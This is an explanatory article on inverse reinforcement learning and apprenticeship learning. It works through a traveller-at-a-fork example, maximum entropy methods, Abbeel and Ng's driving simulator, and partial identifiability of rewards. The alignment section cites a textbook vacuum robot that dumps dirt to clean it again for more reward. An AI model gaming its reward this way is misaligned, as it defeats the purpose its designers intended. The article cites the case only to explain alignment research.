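# Inverse reinforcement learning and apprenticeship learning: what they need to know about a demonstrator's states and actions

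## What inverse reinforcement learning takes in and what it gives back

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system (the learner) observes the behaviour of a person, animal or other machine (the demonstrator) and infers what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. The learner outputs a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in each situation. The demonstrator supposedly acts to make the sum of those numbers as large as possible. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function, and an algorithm finds behaviour that earns a high total.

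Researchers study the inverse problem because good reward functions are hard to write by hand. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging into heavy motorway traffic. A designer can easily reward the car for matching the speed of the vehicle beside it. But the car also has to leave a safe gap behind that vehicle without cutting in too close to the next one, and the designer has to balance these aims by trial and error. Recordings of real drivers merging already exist. Apprenticeship learning, which is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, uses such recordings to perform a task about as well as the demonstrator, often by inferring a reward function.

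Standard methods in both fields assume that the learner knows what situation the demonstrator was in at each moment, how actions change the world, and usually what the demonstrator did. Outside a simulator, some of this information is often missing.

### A traveller at a fork

A small example is enough to define the terms. A traveller at a fork wants to get to a village. One way is a short path across a muddy field. The other is a paved road round the field, three times as long, with two milestones.

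The *state* is the set of facts about the situation at one moment that affect the reward and what happens next. In the simplest version, it is her location, which is the fork, the first milestone, the second milestone or the village. An *action* is what she does at one moment: take the path, take the road or, at a milestone, walk on. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of each next state, given the present state and action. On a clear day, the path is certain to lead to the village and the road to the first milestone. In fog, setting out for the road might put her on the road nine times in ten and on the muddy path one time in ten.

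Suppose she receives a reward of −1 for each stretch she walks, and a further −4 if it is muddy. The road has three dry stretches, for a total of −3, and the path has one muddy stretch, for a total of −5, so the road is better. Many methods also apply *discounting*, which shrinks later rewards. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. At γ = 0.9, the road's total is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71, while the path's stays at −5.

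A *trajectory* is one complete trip: fork, take the road; first milestone, walk on; second milestone, walk on; village. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "at the fork, take the road eight times in ten". An optimal policy has the highest expected total. The states, actions, dynamics, reward and discount factor together make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the traveller got there.

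### Behavioural cloning and apprenticeship learning

Suppose a record shows the traveller taking the road on most mornings. Behavioural cloning takes in her states and actions and gives back a policy. It is supervised learning, as used to train a program to label photographs, with states in place of photographs and actions in place of labels. It needs no reward or dynamics. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes an early success, ALVINN, a 1980s Carnegie Mellon University project in which a small neural network learned to map images to driving actions. The traveller's clone learns to take the road at this fork, and it would keep doing so even if the council paved the field, which is the shorter route.

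Inverse reinforcement learning takes in the same states and actions, plus a description of the dynamics, and gives back a reward function, here a penalty of 1 for each stretch and 4 more for mud. If the field is paved, a planning algorithm using that reward function switches to the short path. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave this argument for learning rewards rather than policies when he introduced the problem in 1998. As Arora and Doshi report it, even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function carries over. That is the best case, because any errors in the reward function carry over too. Cloning avoids this kind of error because it doesn't involve inferring the demonstrator's reasons.

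Apprenticeship learning also gives back a policy, but judges it by how well it performs rather than by whether it copies each move. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that its algorithm comes close to the demonstrator's performance, as measured by the demonstrator's own unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. For example, a learner that on average walks as far as the traveller and gets as muddy as she does must earn the same average total reward, however her reward function weights distance and mud.

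### The problem as Russell and Ng posed it

Russell's original interest was partly scientific. The reward function of a bee or a commuter can't be observed directly, and he suggested that inverse reinforcement learning might supply one for models of human and animal behaviour. Two years later, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the task as "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior" and gave three algorithms for it. Two need the demonstrator's entire policy, including what she would do in states she never visits. The third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories, which they considered the more realistic case. They also had to deal with the fact that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere.

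The modern definition has hardly changed. Arora and Doshi start from a set of trajectories, each a sequence of states and actions, and a Markov decision process without its reward, and ask for the reward function that best explains the trajectories. Their definition also requires that the learner observe every trajectory perfectly.

Most methods then start with a guess at the reward function. They work out how someone with that reward function would behave, compare the result with the recorded behaviour, adjust the guess, and repeat until the two are close enough. The comparison uses the recorded states and actions. The step before it uses the dynamics, because how someone would behave under a reward function depends on what each action leads to.

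### What the learner has to know beforehand

That loop depends on six assumptions. The traveller example shows what happens to the learner's answer when each one fails. In three of the cases, the learner wrongly concludes that the traveller can't stand mud, and nothing in the record shows that this is wrong.

The learner is assumed to know the demonstrator's states. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024), for example, explicitly assumes that the learner can observe all of the agent's states and actions. A state usually includes more than location. Suppose a traveller crosses a field that has dried out after a week without rain, and the record contains only her position. A learner that assumes the field is wet will infer that she barely minds mud, and will recommend the path in November, when it is muddy. Measurements can also be too coarse. If the error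 in her phone's position is larger than the distance between the path and the road, the learner can't tell which way she went and has to weigh both possibilities.

The learner is also given the demonstrator's actions. When outcomes are certain, the actions can be inferred from the states, because someone who gets from the fork to the village in a single step must have taken the path. This isn't always possible in fog, where a traveller who sets out for the road and strays onto the mud passes through the same sequence of places as one who chose the mud. A learner without the actions has to estimate how many of those trips were accidents, and every accident it counts as a choice lowers its estimate of how much the traveller minds the mud.

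According to *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), solutions generally rely on information about the environment's dynamics, either as an explicit transition function or implicitly in the trajectories. Suppose the traveller doesn't mind mud, but the path ends at a footbridge that is under water half the time. When it is, she walks back to the fork and takes the road. She then walks one stretch if the bridge is clear and five if it is flooded (one out, one back and three by road). The average is three, the same as taking the road from the start. If the bridge floods a little more often, she will take the road every day. A learner that has no information about the bridge can then explain her choice only by a dislike of mud, which she doesn't have.

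Someone also has to choose the features in advance. Many methods write the reward as a weighted sum, R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …, where each φ measures one feature of the situation and the learner finds only the weights. If the only features are distance and mud, the learner has to explain every choice with those two. Suppose the traveller goes by road because a friend lives at the second milestone. The learner may account for this by changing the weight on mud, and its predictions will then fail once the friend moves away. Later methods let a neural network build its own features, which helps when the relevant fact is recorded in a form that is hard to use, but not when the record contains no information about the friend.

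The learner also needs a model of how well the demonstrator chooses. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) calls this the behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's preferences relate to their actions. The usual assumption is that the demonstrator is close to optimal, which the abstract of *Where Do You Think You're Going?* describes as central to the field. A common relaxation, which Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treats departures from the optimum as random mistakes. But a traveller who has never heard of the path takes the road every day. Random mistakes wouldn't be so consistent, so the learner infers that she strongly dislikes mud. The analysis in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) suggests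 that very mild errors in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

Last, the demonstrator must have a reward function worth recovering. If the traveller hurries to work on weekdays and strolls on Sundays, she is following two reward functions, and a learner that fits a single one to the whole record will describe neither. If she follows whoever is walking in front, there may be no reward function to find. A real reward function can also be useless to the learner. For example, the traveller may avoid mud to protect her new shoes, but a delivery robot on tracks doesn't have that reason to avoid it.

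### Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Several of the methods for incomplete records build on one idea from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It replaces the perfect demonstrator with one who usually, but not always, picks the better trajectory:

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

Here τ is a trajectory, R(τ) is the total reward along it, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two trajectories with the same total reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by e, about 2.7. With the original rewards, the road (−3) is two units better than the path (−5), so the traveller takes the road about 88 per cent of the time and the path about 12 per cent.

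The learner works backwards from choices to costs. Suppose the record shows the traveller taking the road on eight mornings out of ten. Under the formula, odds of four to one mean a gap of ln 4, about 1.39, between the two routes' totals. If a stretch of walking costs 1, mud must cost about 3.4 more. The record determines only the gap, so a different cost of walking would give a different cost of mud. A learner that assumed perfect choice could explain the same record only if the traveller were exactly indifferent between the two routes.

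For larger problems, the learner finds the weights by small corrections. If it starts with a penalty of 4 for mud, the formula predicts 0.12 muddy stretches per trip, but the recorded average is 0.2, so the learner lowers the penalty slightly. The corrections stop when the predicted averages match the recorded ones. The recorded averages are the demonstrator's feature expectations, and matching them gives the same guarantee of equal performance that apprenticeship learning relies on. Ziebart and colleagues added a way to choose among the many distributions over trajectories that match. They take the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow and so adds no preference beyond what is needed to match the data. When outcomes are certain, that distribution is the exponential formula above.

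Ziebart and colleagues score whole trajectories, whereas Bayesian methods from the year before scored each action, making its probability proportional to the exponential of the best total reward still available after it. They show the difference with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. Scoring whole trajectories gives each route a probability of one third, while scoring each action gives the separate route half and the other two a quarter each, only because of where the routes branch.

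If outcomes are certain, a learner can use the formula to score a trajectory recorded without actions, because the reward in this method depends on features of the states along the way. The learner still needs the dynamics to work out which other trajectories were possible and compute Z.

The method is harder to apply when outcomes are random. Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that multiplies exp(R(τ)) by the probability that the world produces that sequence of states, and assumes that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. In the flooding footbridge example, a traveller who doesn't mind mud earns −3 for certain on the road. On the path she earns −1 or −5 with equal chance, which is also −3 on average. Yet the approximation gives the path a probability of about 79 per cent, because exp(−1) is so much larger than exp(−3) that the lucky outcome more than makes up for the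 unlucky one. If she in fact splits her mornings evenly between the two routes, a learner using this formula would have to wrongly infer that she dislikes the path, to explain why she takes it less often than predicted.

Gleave and Toyer derive a bias of this kind from the entropy itself. The entropy of whole trajectories includes the world's randomness as well as the demonstrator's, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain results. Ziebart also proposed the remedy, maximum *causal* entropy, which includes only the randomness in the demonstrator's choices, given what the demonstrator could know at the time. It gives the path and the road a probability of 50 per cent each. In 2022 Gleave and Toyer called it the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning. The two versions are equivalent when the dynamics are deterministic.

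### Why alignment researchers took it up

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, which people are bad at writing down. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) repeat a textbook example of a vacuum-cleaning robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by endlessly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. If machines could learn what people want by watching what they do, nobody would need to write the reward function. AIhub describes the most ambitious version, in which a system would learn human preferences from raw observations of human behaviour.

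Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in simply inferring a person's reward function and then acting on it. The first is that a robot that adopts a coffee drinker's reward function will try to get coffee for itself. They fix this by giving the robot the permanent aim of maximising the *person's* reward, which it does better as it learns what that reward is. The second is that standard methods assume the person acts as if nobody were watching, and acting efficiently can be a poor way to teach.

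Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an alternative to standard inverse reinforcement learning, is a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows the numbers that define it. At each step, both players observe the current state, act, and observe each other's actions.

In one of their examples, a human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If a paperclip is worth 0.51 to the human and a staple 0.49, a human acting as if alone makes two paperclips. The robot, which starts by treating every split of value as equally likely, infers that paperclips are worth more, but not by how much, so it makes 90 of them, for a total value of 46.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot infers that they are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. The human's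 first move is then worth 0.02 less, but the total is about 4 higher.

Of the six assumptions, this relaxes the one about how the demonstrator chooses, since the human may now teach instead of just performing the task. The assumptions about observation remain, and the mathematics depends on them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the game reduces to a planning problem for a single agent, in which the robot needs to track only the current state and its estimate of the human's reward. The proof works because the reward is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used the fact that the human has full information to reduce the computation exponentially and to drop the requirement that the human be rational.

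*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that demonstrating a behaviour is often a slow way to communicate what one wants. In its example, asking a machine to make coffee every morning at eight is much easier than making it oneself at that time for several days while the machine watches. Another alternative to demonstrations is to ask people which of two behaviours they prefer.

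A more basic problem is that inverse reinforcement learning was meant to learn from raw observations of a person, which are video, sound or sensor logs, but the algorithms start from a finished table of states and actions. The proposal *IRL in General Environments* points out that researchers often don't specify how to turn those observations into such a table, or how the machine would know which actions were open to the person.

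## The driving simulator: a demonstrator whose states are fully recorded

Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they said they couldn't confidently write down a reward function for driving well. Replaying a recorded drive wouldn't work, because the traffic is different every time. So one of them drove for two minutes on a simulated highway, and they used the recording to try to teach a learner that driving style.

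The simulator logged the state at every moment without error and supplied the dynamics. The learner lacked only the reward function and the driver's actions, and it didn't need the actions.

### Why matching averages is enough

Abbeel and Ng assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of k known features:

R*(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s), or w*·φ(s) for short

Each feature lies between 0 and 1. For example, one might be 1 when the car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise. The learner isn't given the weights w*, whose absolute values add up to at most 1. This keeps the reward at each step between −1 and 1, so the discounted total is at most 1/(1−γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99.

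If each moment in the right lane is worth 0.3, the right lane contributes 0.3 times the discounted time spent there. The same goes for every other feature, so the expected total reward of a policy π is

V(π) = w*·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The list μ(π) holds the policy's k feature expectations. Call the demonstrator's list μ_E, and suppose the learner has found a policy π̃ whose list is within a distance ε of it. Then

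|V(π̃) − V(π_E)| = |w*·(μ(π̃) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w*‖ · ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 · ε = ε

The first step substitutes the formula for V. The second uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two lists of numbers is at most the product of the lists' Euclidean lengths. The last step holds because weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1 have a Euclidean length of at most 1.

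This proof holds whatever the true weights are, so the learner comes within ε of the demonstrator under every reward function of this form at once. It also doesn't require the demonstrator to be optimal.

### Guess, plan, compare, repeat

The learner still has to find such a policy. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with a length of at most 1, under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin.
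3. If that margin is ε or less, stop.
4. Otherwise, treat those weights as the reward function, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for it, compute that policy's feature expectations, and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning step. It finds the widest gap between the point representing the demonstrator's feature expectations and the points representing those of the learner's policies. A support vector machine, a standard tool for separating two groups of data, solves the same problem. Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version, the projection method, which doesn't need a support vector machine solver and converged slightly faster in their tests.

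The traveller at the fork, who takes the road on eight mornings out of ten, illustrates the loop. Each trip has two features, the number of stretches walked and the number of muddy stretches, and we ignore discounting. Always taking the path gives (1, 1), always taking the road gives (3, 0), and her own average is (2.6, 0.2). If the learner starts with the path, her average minus the path's is (1.6, −0.8). The weights that most favour her over the path point in that direction, with about +0.89 for each stretch and −0.45 for each muddy one. Under those weights, the best policy is to take the road every day.

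The learner now has two policies, and her average lies on the straight line between them, four fifths of the way towards the road. No weights make her outperform both, so the loop stops. If the learner takes the road with probability 0.8 each morning, it earns the same as she does, −3.4 a trip under the original rewards. But it reached this result using weights that reward walking, which she dislikes.

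When the loop stops, at least one of the policies is within ε of the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are, but the learner can't identify which one. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a person look through the policies and choose an acceptable one. The learner can also mix them, as in the traveller example, by picking one at random at the start of each run. The mixture needs at most k + 1 policies and has the right averages, but it may not behave much like the demonstrator. If a driver divides her time equally between the left and right lanes, the learner might pick one lane at random and stay in it for the whole trip.

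Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the weights in step 2 as a classifier that distinguishes the demonstrator from the learner. This helps explain a failure that the proof rules out by assuming perfect planning. Suppose a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, and the learner can't master the move. The weights that best separate the two will then reward collecting stars. A learner trained on those weights tries to collect stars and may score very few points, even if it could have matched the person's score without any. The article proposes that the person stop collecting stars and demonstrate again.

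### When the learner can do without actions

Abbeel and Ng define a demonstration as a sequence of states. The algorithm never uses the driver's steering commands. Step 2 uses only the demonstrator's feature expectations, which are averages over states, and in step 4 the learner chooses its own actions in the simulator.

This works even when outcomes are random. When the traveller walks in fog, her recorded states don't show which muddy trips were accidents. But a learner that knows the dynamics doesn't have to separate her accidents from her choices, because it compares her trips with trips it simulates in the same fog, which go astray at the same rate.

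The learner can do without the demonstrator's actions only if the reward depends on states alone. If a driver also dislikes the effort of braking hard, one of the features has to measure braking. Abbeel and Ng note that the algorithm handles features of states and actions without any change, but the learner then needs the demonstrator's actions to compute the feature averages. Sometimes the designer can avoid this by adding something to the state that reveals the action, such as the car's deceleration.

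The learner must also know the dynamics or have a simulator. Otherwise it has to estimate the probability of each next state given the current state and action, which it can't do from states alone. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with unknown dynamics by also recording the demonstrator's actions. Their learner fits a model to the recording, plans with it, tries the plan on the real system and adds the results to its data. It repeats these steps until it performs about as well as the demonstrator. In that work the reward function is given, and the learner uses the demonstrations to learn the dynamics.

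Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025) proved in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that, without the actions or the dynamics, no amount of recorded data is enough in general. The learner then has to experiment for itself, as the later robots that learn from states alone do.

### How many demonstrations are enough

The proof above treats μ_E as exact, but the learner can only estimate it from a finite number of recordings. Abbeel and Ng show that the learner comes within ε of the demonstrator's performance, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of trajectories m satisfies

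m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

If there are k = 64 features and γ = 0.99, the largest possible total is 100. With an allowed shortfall of ε = 10 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, 2k/(ε(1−γ))² is 128/0.01, or 12,800, and the logarithm of 128/0.05 is about 7.85. Multiplying the two gives about 100,000 trajectories. For a shortfall of 1, the figure is about ten million.

These numbers are sufficient but may be far more than necessary. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average using only the range of the measurements, so it covers features whose totals vary anywhere between 0 and 100 from one trajectory to the next. It also requires each of the 64 averages to be accurate to within 0.625, in case the errors add up in the worst possible way.

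Part of the excess comes from the proof. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire (2007) derived a bound without the leading factor of k for a related algorithm, and they believe their analysis also covers the 2004 method. In the same example, their bound gives about 14,000 trajectories if planning and the other steps are exact. This bound is lower because the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. The error in the total reward then can't exceed the largest error in any single feature, so the learner can estimate each feature less precisely.

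The factor 1/(ε(1−γ))² can't be removed in the worst case. Moulin and colleagues prove this with a world of two states, one with a higher reward than the other, and a demonstrator who spends slightly more than half the time in the better one. A learner that sees only states needs many observations to tell which one the demonstrator prefers. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state and the learner can see the actions, behavioural cloning needs data in proportion to 1/ε instead of 1/ε², so leaving out the actions can mean that the learner needs many more demonstrations.

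Abbeel and Ng's formula doesn't depend on the number of states or the complexity of the demonstrator's policy. This is the main attraction of learning a few weights instead of an action for every state, but it holds only when the learner is given the dynamics. In Syed and Schapire's sketch of how to estimate the dynamics from demonstrations, the number of demonstrations that suffices grows with the cube of the number of states.

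### The gridworld

Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 cells. At each step the agent tries to move in one of the four compass directions, but 30 per cent of the time it makes a random move instead. They divided the grid into 64 square regions, each with a feature that equals 1 when the agent is inside that region. On average about one region in ten carries a reward of random size. The demonstrator follows the optimal policy.

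They compared the algorithm with three simpler methods. "Mimic the expert" takes the demonstrator's action in any cell that appears in the demonstrations and moves at random everywhere else. The other two methods use a single rule for each region of 256 cells. One chooses actions in proportion to how often the demonstrator took them there, and the other always takes the most frequent action. These two do better than mimicry when there are few demonstrations, because they generalise from one cell to its neighbours, but they never reach the demonstrator's performance because a single rule is too crude for a whole region.

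The number of demonstrations ranged from 1 to 100,000. Abbeel and Ng report that their algorithm needed "only a few" to approach the demonstrator's performance, far fewer than the other methods. It needed even fewer when they specified in advance which regions carried rewards, because this reduces k.

The experiment has the same k and γ as the worked example, so the gap between "a few" and 100,000 shows how cautious the bound is. The choice of features explains part of the gap. The agent can be in only one region at a time, so the 64 discounted totals always sum to 100 and can't all range from 0 to 100 as the proof allows. A demonstrator who heads straight for the rewarded regions and stays near them also reveals most of what matters in one or two trips.

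The comparison with the other methods is uneven. They used the demonstrator's actions, which Abbeel and Ng's algorithm ignores, but the algorithm used the exact transition probabilities, which the others didn't use. The results therefore show that a good model of the world can more than make up for not seeing the actions, but not that the algorithm would outperform the other methods without such a model. Abbeel and Ng also scored the best policy the algorithm produced, and identifying it requires knowing the true reward. A real user would have to choose a policy by eye or use the mixture.

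### Five ways to drive

On the simulated highway, the learner's car travels at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. It can steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Because its speed is fixed, leaving the road is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash. Five of the 15 features record which lane or verge the car is on. The other ten record the distance in car lengths to the nearest car in the same lane, where zero means a collision.

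One author demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, which gave 1,200 recorded moments per style. The "nice" driver avoids collisions above all and prefers the right lane. The "nasty" driver hits as many cars as possible. The third keeps to the right lane and leaves the road to avoid cars. The fourth drives off the road on the right and comes back to hit cars. The fifth stays in the middle lane and ignores everyone else. For each style, the algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and a person then chose one of the resulting policies by inspection.

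The table gives the percentage of time spent in each situation, first by the driver and then by the learner, and the weight the chosen policy's reward function put on collisions.

| Style | In collision | Middle lane | Right lane | Off road, right | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0 / 0.01 | 20 / 23 | 60 / 60 | 7 / 8 | −0.077 |
| Nasty | 11.7 / 13.3 | 47 / 32 | 47 / 58 | 0 / 0 | +0.234 |
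| Right lane, nice | 0 / 0 | 0.3 / 0 | 71 / 74 | 29 / 26 | −0.106 |
| Right lane, nasty | 6.0 / 5.7 | 0.3 / 0 | 29 / 27 | 71 / 73 | +0.108 |
| Middle lane | 6.0 / 5.4 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | +0.009 |

Most of the learner's figures are close to the driver's. The worst match is the nasty style, where the learner spent 32 per cent of its time in the middle lane and the driver 47 per cent, though their collision rates were similar. Abbeel and Ng judged that the learner had qualitatively reproduced all five styles. They couldn't measure its performance against the true reward, because the driver never specified one.

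The theory does not guarantee success in this experiment, because with 15 features, a single trajectory and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the bound allows a shortfall about 14 times the largest possible total. The learner probably did well because two minutes of driving contain many separate encounters with traffic, so one recording provides much of the information that many short ones would.

The nasty style also shows that the algorithm reproduces bad driving as readily as good. Syed and Schapire point out that matching feature expectations makes the learner perform about as well as the demonstrator, even when the demonstrator drives badly. They tested the projection method in a similar simulator with a driver who went slowly and aimed for other cars and the grass. The driver and the learner both averaged 2.23 collisions a second.

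Their own algorithm also receives the signs of the weights, which specify in advance that speed is good and that collisions and leaving the road are bad. Given a demonstration by the same driver, it drove at medium speed and hit nothing. It produced the same figures without a demonstrator, so in that case the good driving came from the signs, not the demonstration.

### When the wrong reward function does no harm

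Abbeel and Ng don't claim to recover the demonstrator's reward function, but they observe that the weights their algorithm finds generally make intuitive sense, and most of those in the table do. The nice driver's weight on collisions is negative, and the nasty driver's is strongly positive. But the middle-lane driver was supposed to ignore other cars, and the learner's weight on collisions is slightly positive. The learner also penalises the right lane almost twice as heavily as the left (−0.51 against −0.28), though nothing in the description of that style distinguishes them. Weights that matched the description would also keep the car in the middle lane, so even a complete recording gives no reason to prefer one set to the other. The reason for this ambiguity is a separate problem.

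None of this matters if the learner only has to do the same task in the same world, because the guarantee covers every set of weights, including the true one. The weights from step 2 are only a means of finding policies, and a later method works without a separately learned reward function. That method, from *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024), improves the policy directly, using the difference between the demonstrator's feature totals and the learner's, and also learns the features from data. Given one demonstration without actions, plus practice in the simulator, it scored 16 per cent higher than competing methods on average across ten simulated control tasks.

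The guarantee depends on the list of features. If the true reward includes something that no combination of the features captures, the learner can fall short by an amount that builds up over time. With γ = 0.99, a discrepancy of 0.05 at each time step can add 5 to the demonstrator's total and take 5 from the learner's. This gap of 10 is as large as the shortfall allowed in the worked example, and more demonstrations won't reduce it.

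The weights start to matter when the world changes and the learner has to plan again. If the council paves the muddy field, the traveller switches to the short path. The learner matched her averages exactly while the field was muddy, but its weights still add +0.89 for every stretch walked. If it plans with those weights now, it will take the road every morning and walk three times as far as she does.

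## A complete record that still leaves the reward uncertain

The learner that kept to the road after the council paved the field wouldn't have been corrected by more mornings of data. While the field was muddy, the road was the better route whether the demonstrator liked walking or disliked mud. Researchers call this *partial identifiability*, meaning that even unlimited data narrows the reward function only to a set of candidates. How much this matters depends on how the learner uses the candidate it picks.

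### Every reward function that fits

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out exactly which reward functions make a given policy optimal. They assume that the reward depends only on the state. To keep the notation short, call whatever the demonstrator does in each state "action 1", and any alternative "action a". The matrix P₁ holds the probability of moving from each state to each other state under action 1, and P_a holds the same for action a. R lists the reward of each state. V lists the discounted total that the demonstrator can expect from each state onwards, which is the state's own reward plus the discounted value of wherever action 1 leads:

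V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

Here I is the identity matrix. Now compare the two actions. The reward for being in the present state is the same whichever one the demonstrator takes, so it cancels, as Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, shows line by line. Only the destinations matter. Action 1 is optimal everywhere if and only if, from every state, its destinations are worth at least as much on average as those of any alternative:

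P₁V ≥ P_aV for every other action a

Putting in the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition holds, whatever the demonstrator did. The same is true of any constant reward, because every state then has the same value.

For the traveller, the condition shrinks to one line. Suppose she always takes the road. Rewards here belong to places, so count the muddy field as a place, and let the village have a reward of 0. Her only choice is at the fork, and at γ = 0.9 the road is optimal if

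R(first milestone) + 0.9 × R(second milestone) ≥ R(field)

We can learn nothing more from her behaviour, which is consistent with hating the field, liking milestones, or not caring about anything.

To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell pick the reward function under which the demonstrator's action beats the next best one by the widest margin. They cap the size of each reward, because otherwise multiplying every reward by ten would widen the margin tenfold. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they also subtract a penalty for every unit of reward, which pushes most states' rewards to zero.

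When rewards must lie between −1 and +1 and there is no penalty, giving both milestones +1 and the field −1 produces the widest margin. If the village can have a reward too, the method makes it −1, as though the traveller took the long way to delay arriving. This adds only 0.09 to the margin, so a penalty of 0.1 per unit removes the village's reward. A penalty of 0.95 also removes the reward at the second milestone, and any penalty above 1 returns the learner to a reward of zero everywhere. The heuristic gives a simple answer, but nothing she did favours that answer over the others.

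Demonstrators who make mistakes reveal more about their reward. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2021) points out that a constant reward no longer explains every behaviour under the maximum entropy model. If the traveller were indifferent, she would split her mornings evenly between the two routes, so taking the road eight times in ten rules out indifference, though a large set of candidate rewards still fits her choices.

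### Moving reward around

*Reward shaping* adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward for each step, where Φ, the *potential*, is any function that gives a number to each state. In the table, the original rewards are the traveller's usual ones (−1 for each stretch and a further −4 for mud), γ is 0.9, and Φ is 30 at the first milestone and 0 everywhere else.

| Step | Original reward | Shaping term | New reward |
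|---|---|---|---|
| Fork to first milestone | −1 | 0.9 × 30 − 0 = +27 | +26 |
| First milestone to second | −1 | 0.9 × 0 − 30 = −30 | −31 |
| Second milestone to village | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Fork to village by the path | −5 | 0 | −5 |

Under the new rewards, the road's total is 26 − 0.9 × 31 − 0.81 × 1 = −2.71, as before, and the path's is still −5. The traveller gains 27 on arriving at the milestone and loses 30 on leaving it one step later, but discounting reduces that loss to 27. The same cancellation happens at every state along any route, so shaping can only change the total by the potential of the starting state, which all the routes share. The course notes *Inverse RL* prove more generally that the value of every action in a state falls by the same Φ(state), so the best action stays the best.

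Her mistakes don't help us tell the two reward functions apart. The gap between the two routes is 2.29 under both, so a noisy traveller would choose the road equally often whether she dislikes mud or is overjoyed to reach a milestone and miserable to leave it.

This uncertainty is harmless for a learner that only has to act in the same world. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for the three models of the demonstrator that most methods use. Two of them, the maximum causal entropy model and the Boltzmann-rational model, allow for mistakes. The Boltzmann-rational model scores each action as the early Bayesian methods did, but first multiplies the totals by a number β that sets how reliably the demonstrator chooses well. If either of these two models is correct and the data are unlimited, every remaining candidate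 ranks all possible policies in the same order as the true reward function.

The third model, perfect optimality, leaves the reward more uncertain. The candidate rewards all make the same policies best, but in all but the most trivial worlds they can rank the other policies differently. If the traveller never takes the path, the learner can't tell whether she finds it slightly worse than the road or unbearable. That matters when the learner can't carry out the best policy and has to choose another, like the video-game player that couldn't master collecting the star.

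Apprenticeship learning in an unchanged world needs even less than this, since Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds whichever reward function is the true one.

### When the fog lifts

A reward function that fits the recorded trips can fail when the learner uses it in different conditions. Suppose every recorded trip took place in the fog that sends the traveller onto the mud one time in ten when she sets out for the road. Suppose also that the learner's reward function matches the true one, except that when she sets out for the road it is 3 lower if she reaches the milestone and 27 higher if she strays onto the mud. The average change is −2.7 + 2.7 = 0, so it doesn't affect what she does in fog. On a clear day she never strays, so only the reduction of 3 applies. The road's total is then −5.71 against −5 for the path, and a learner with this reward function takes the path into the mud.

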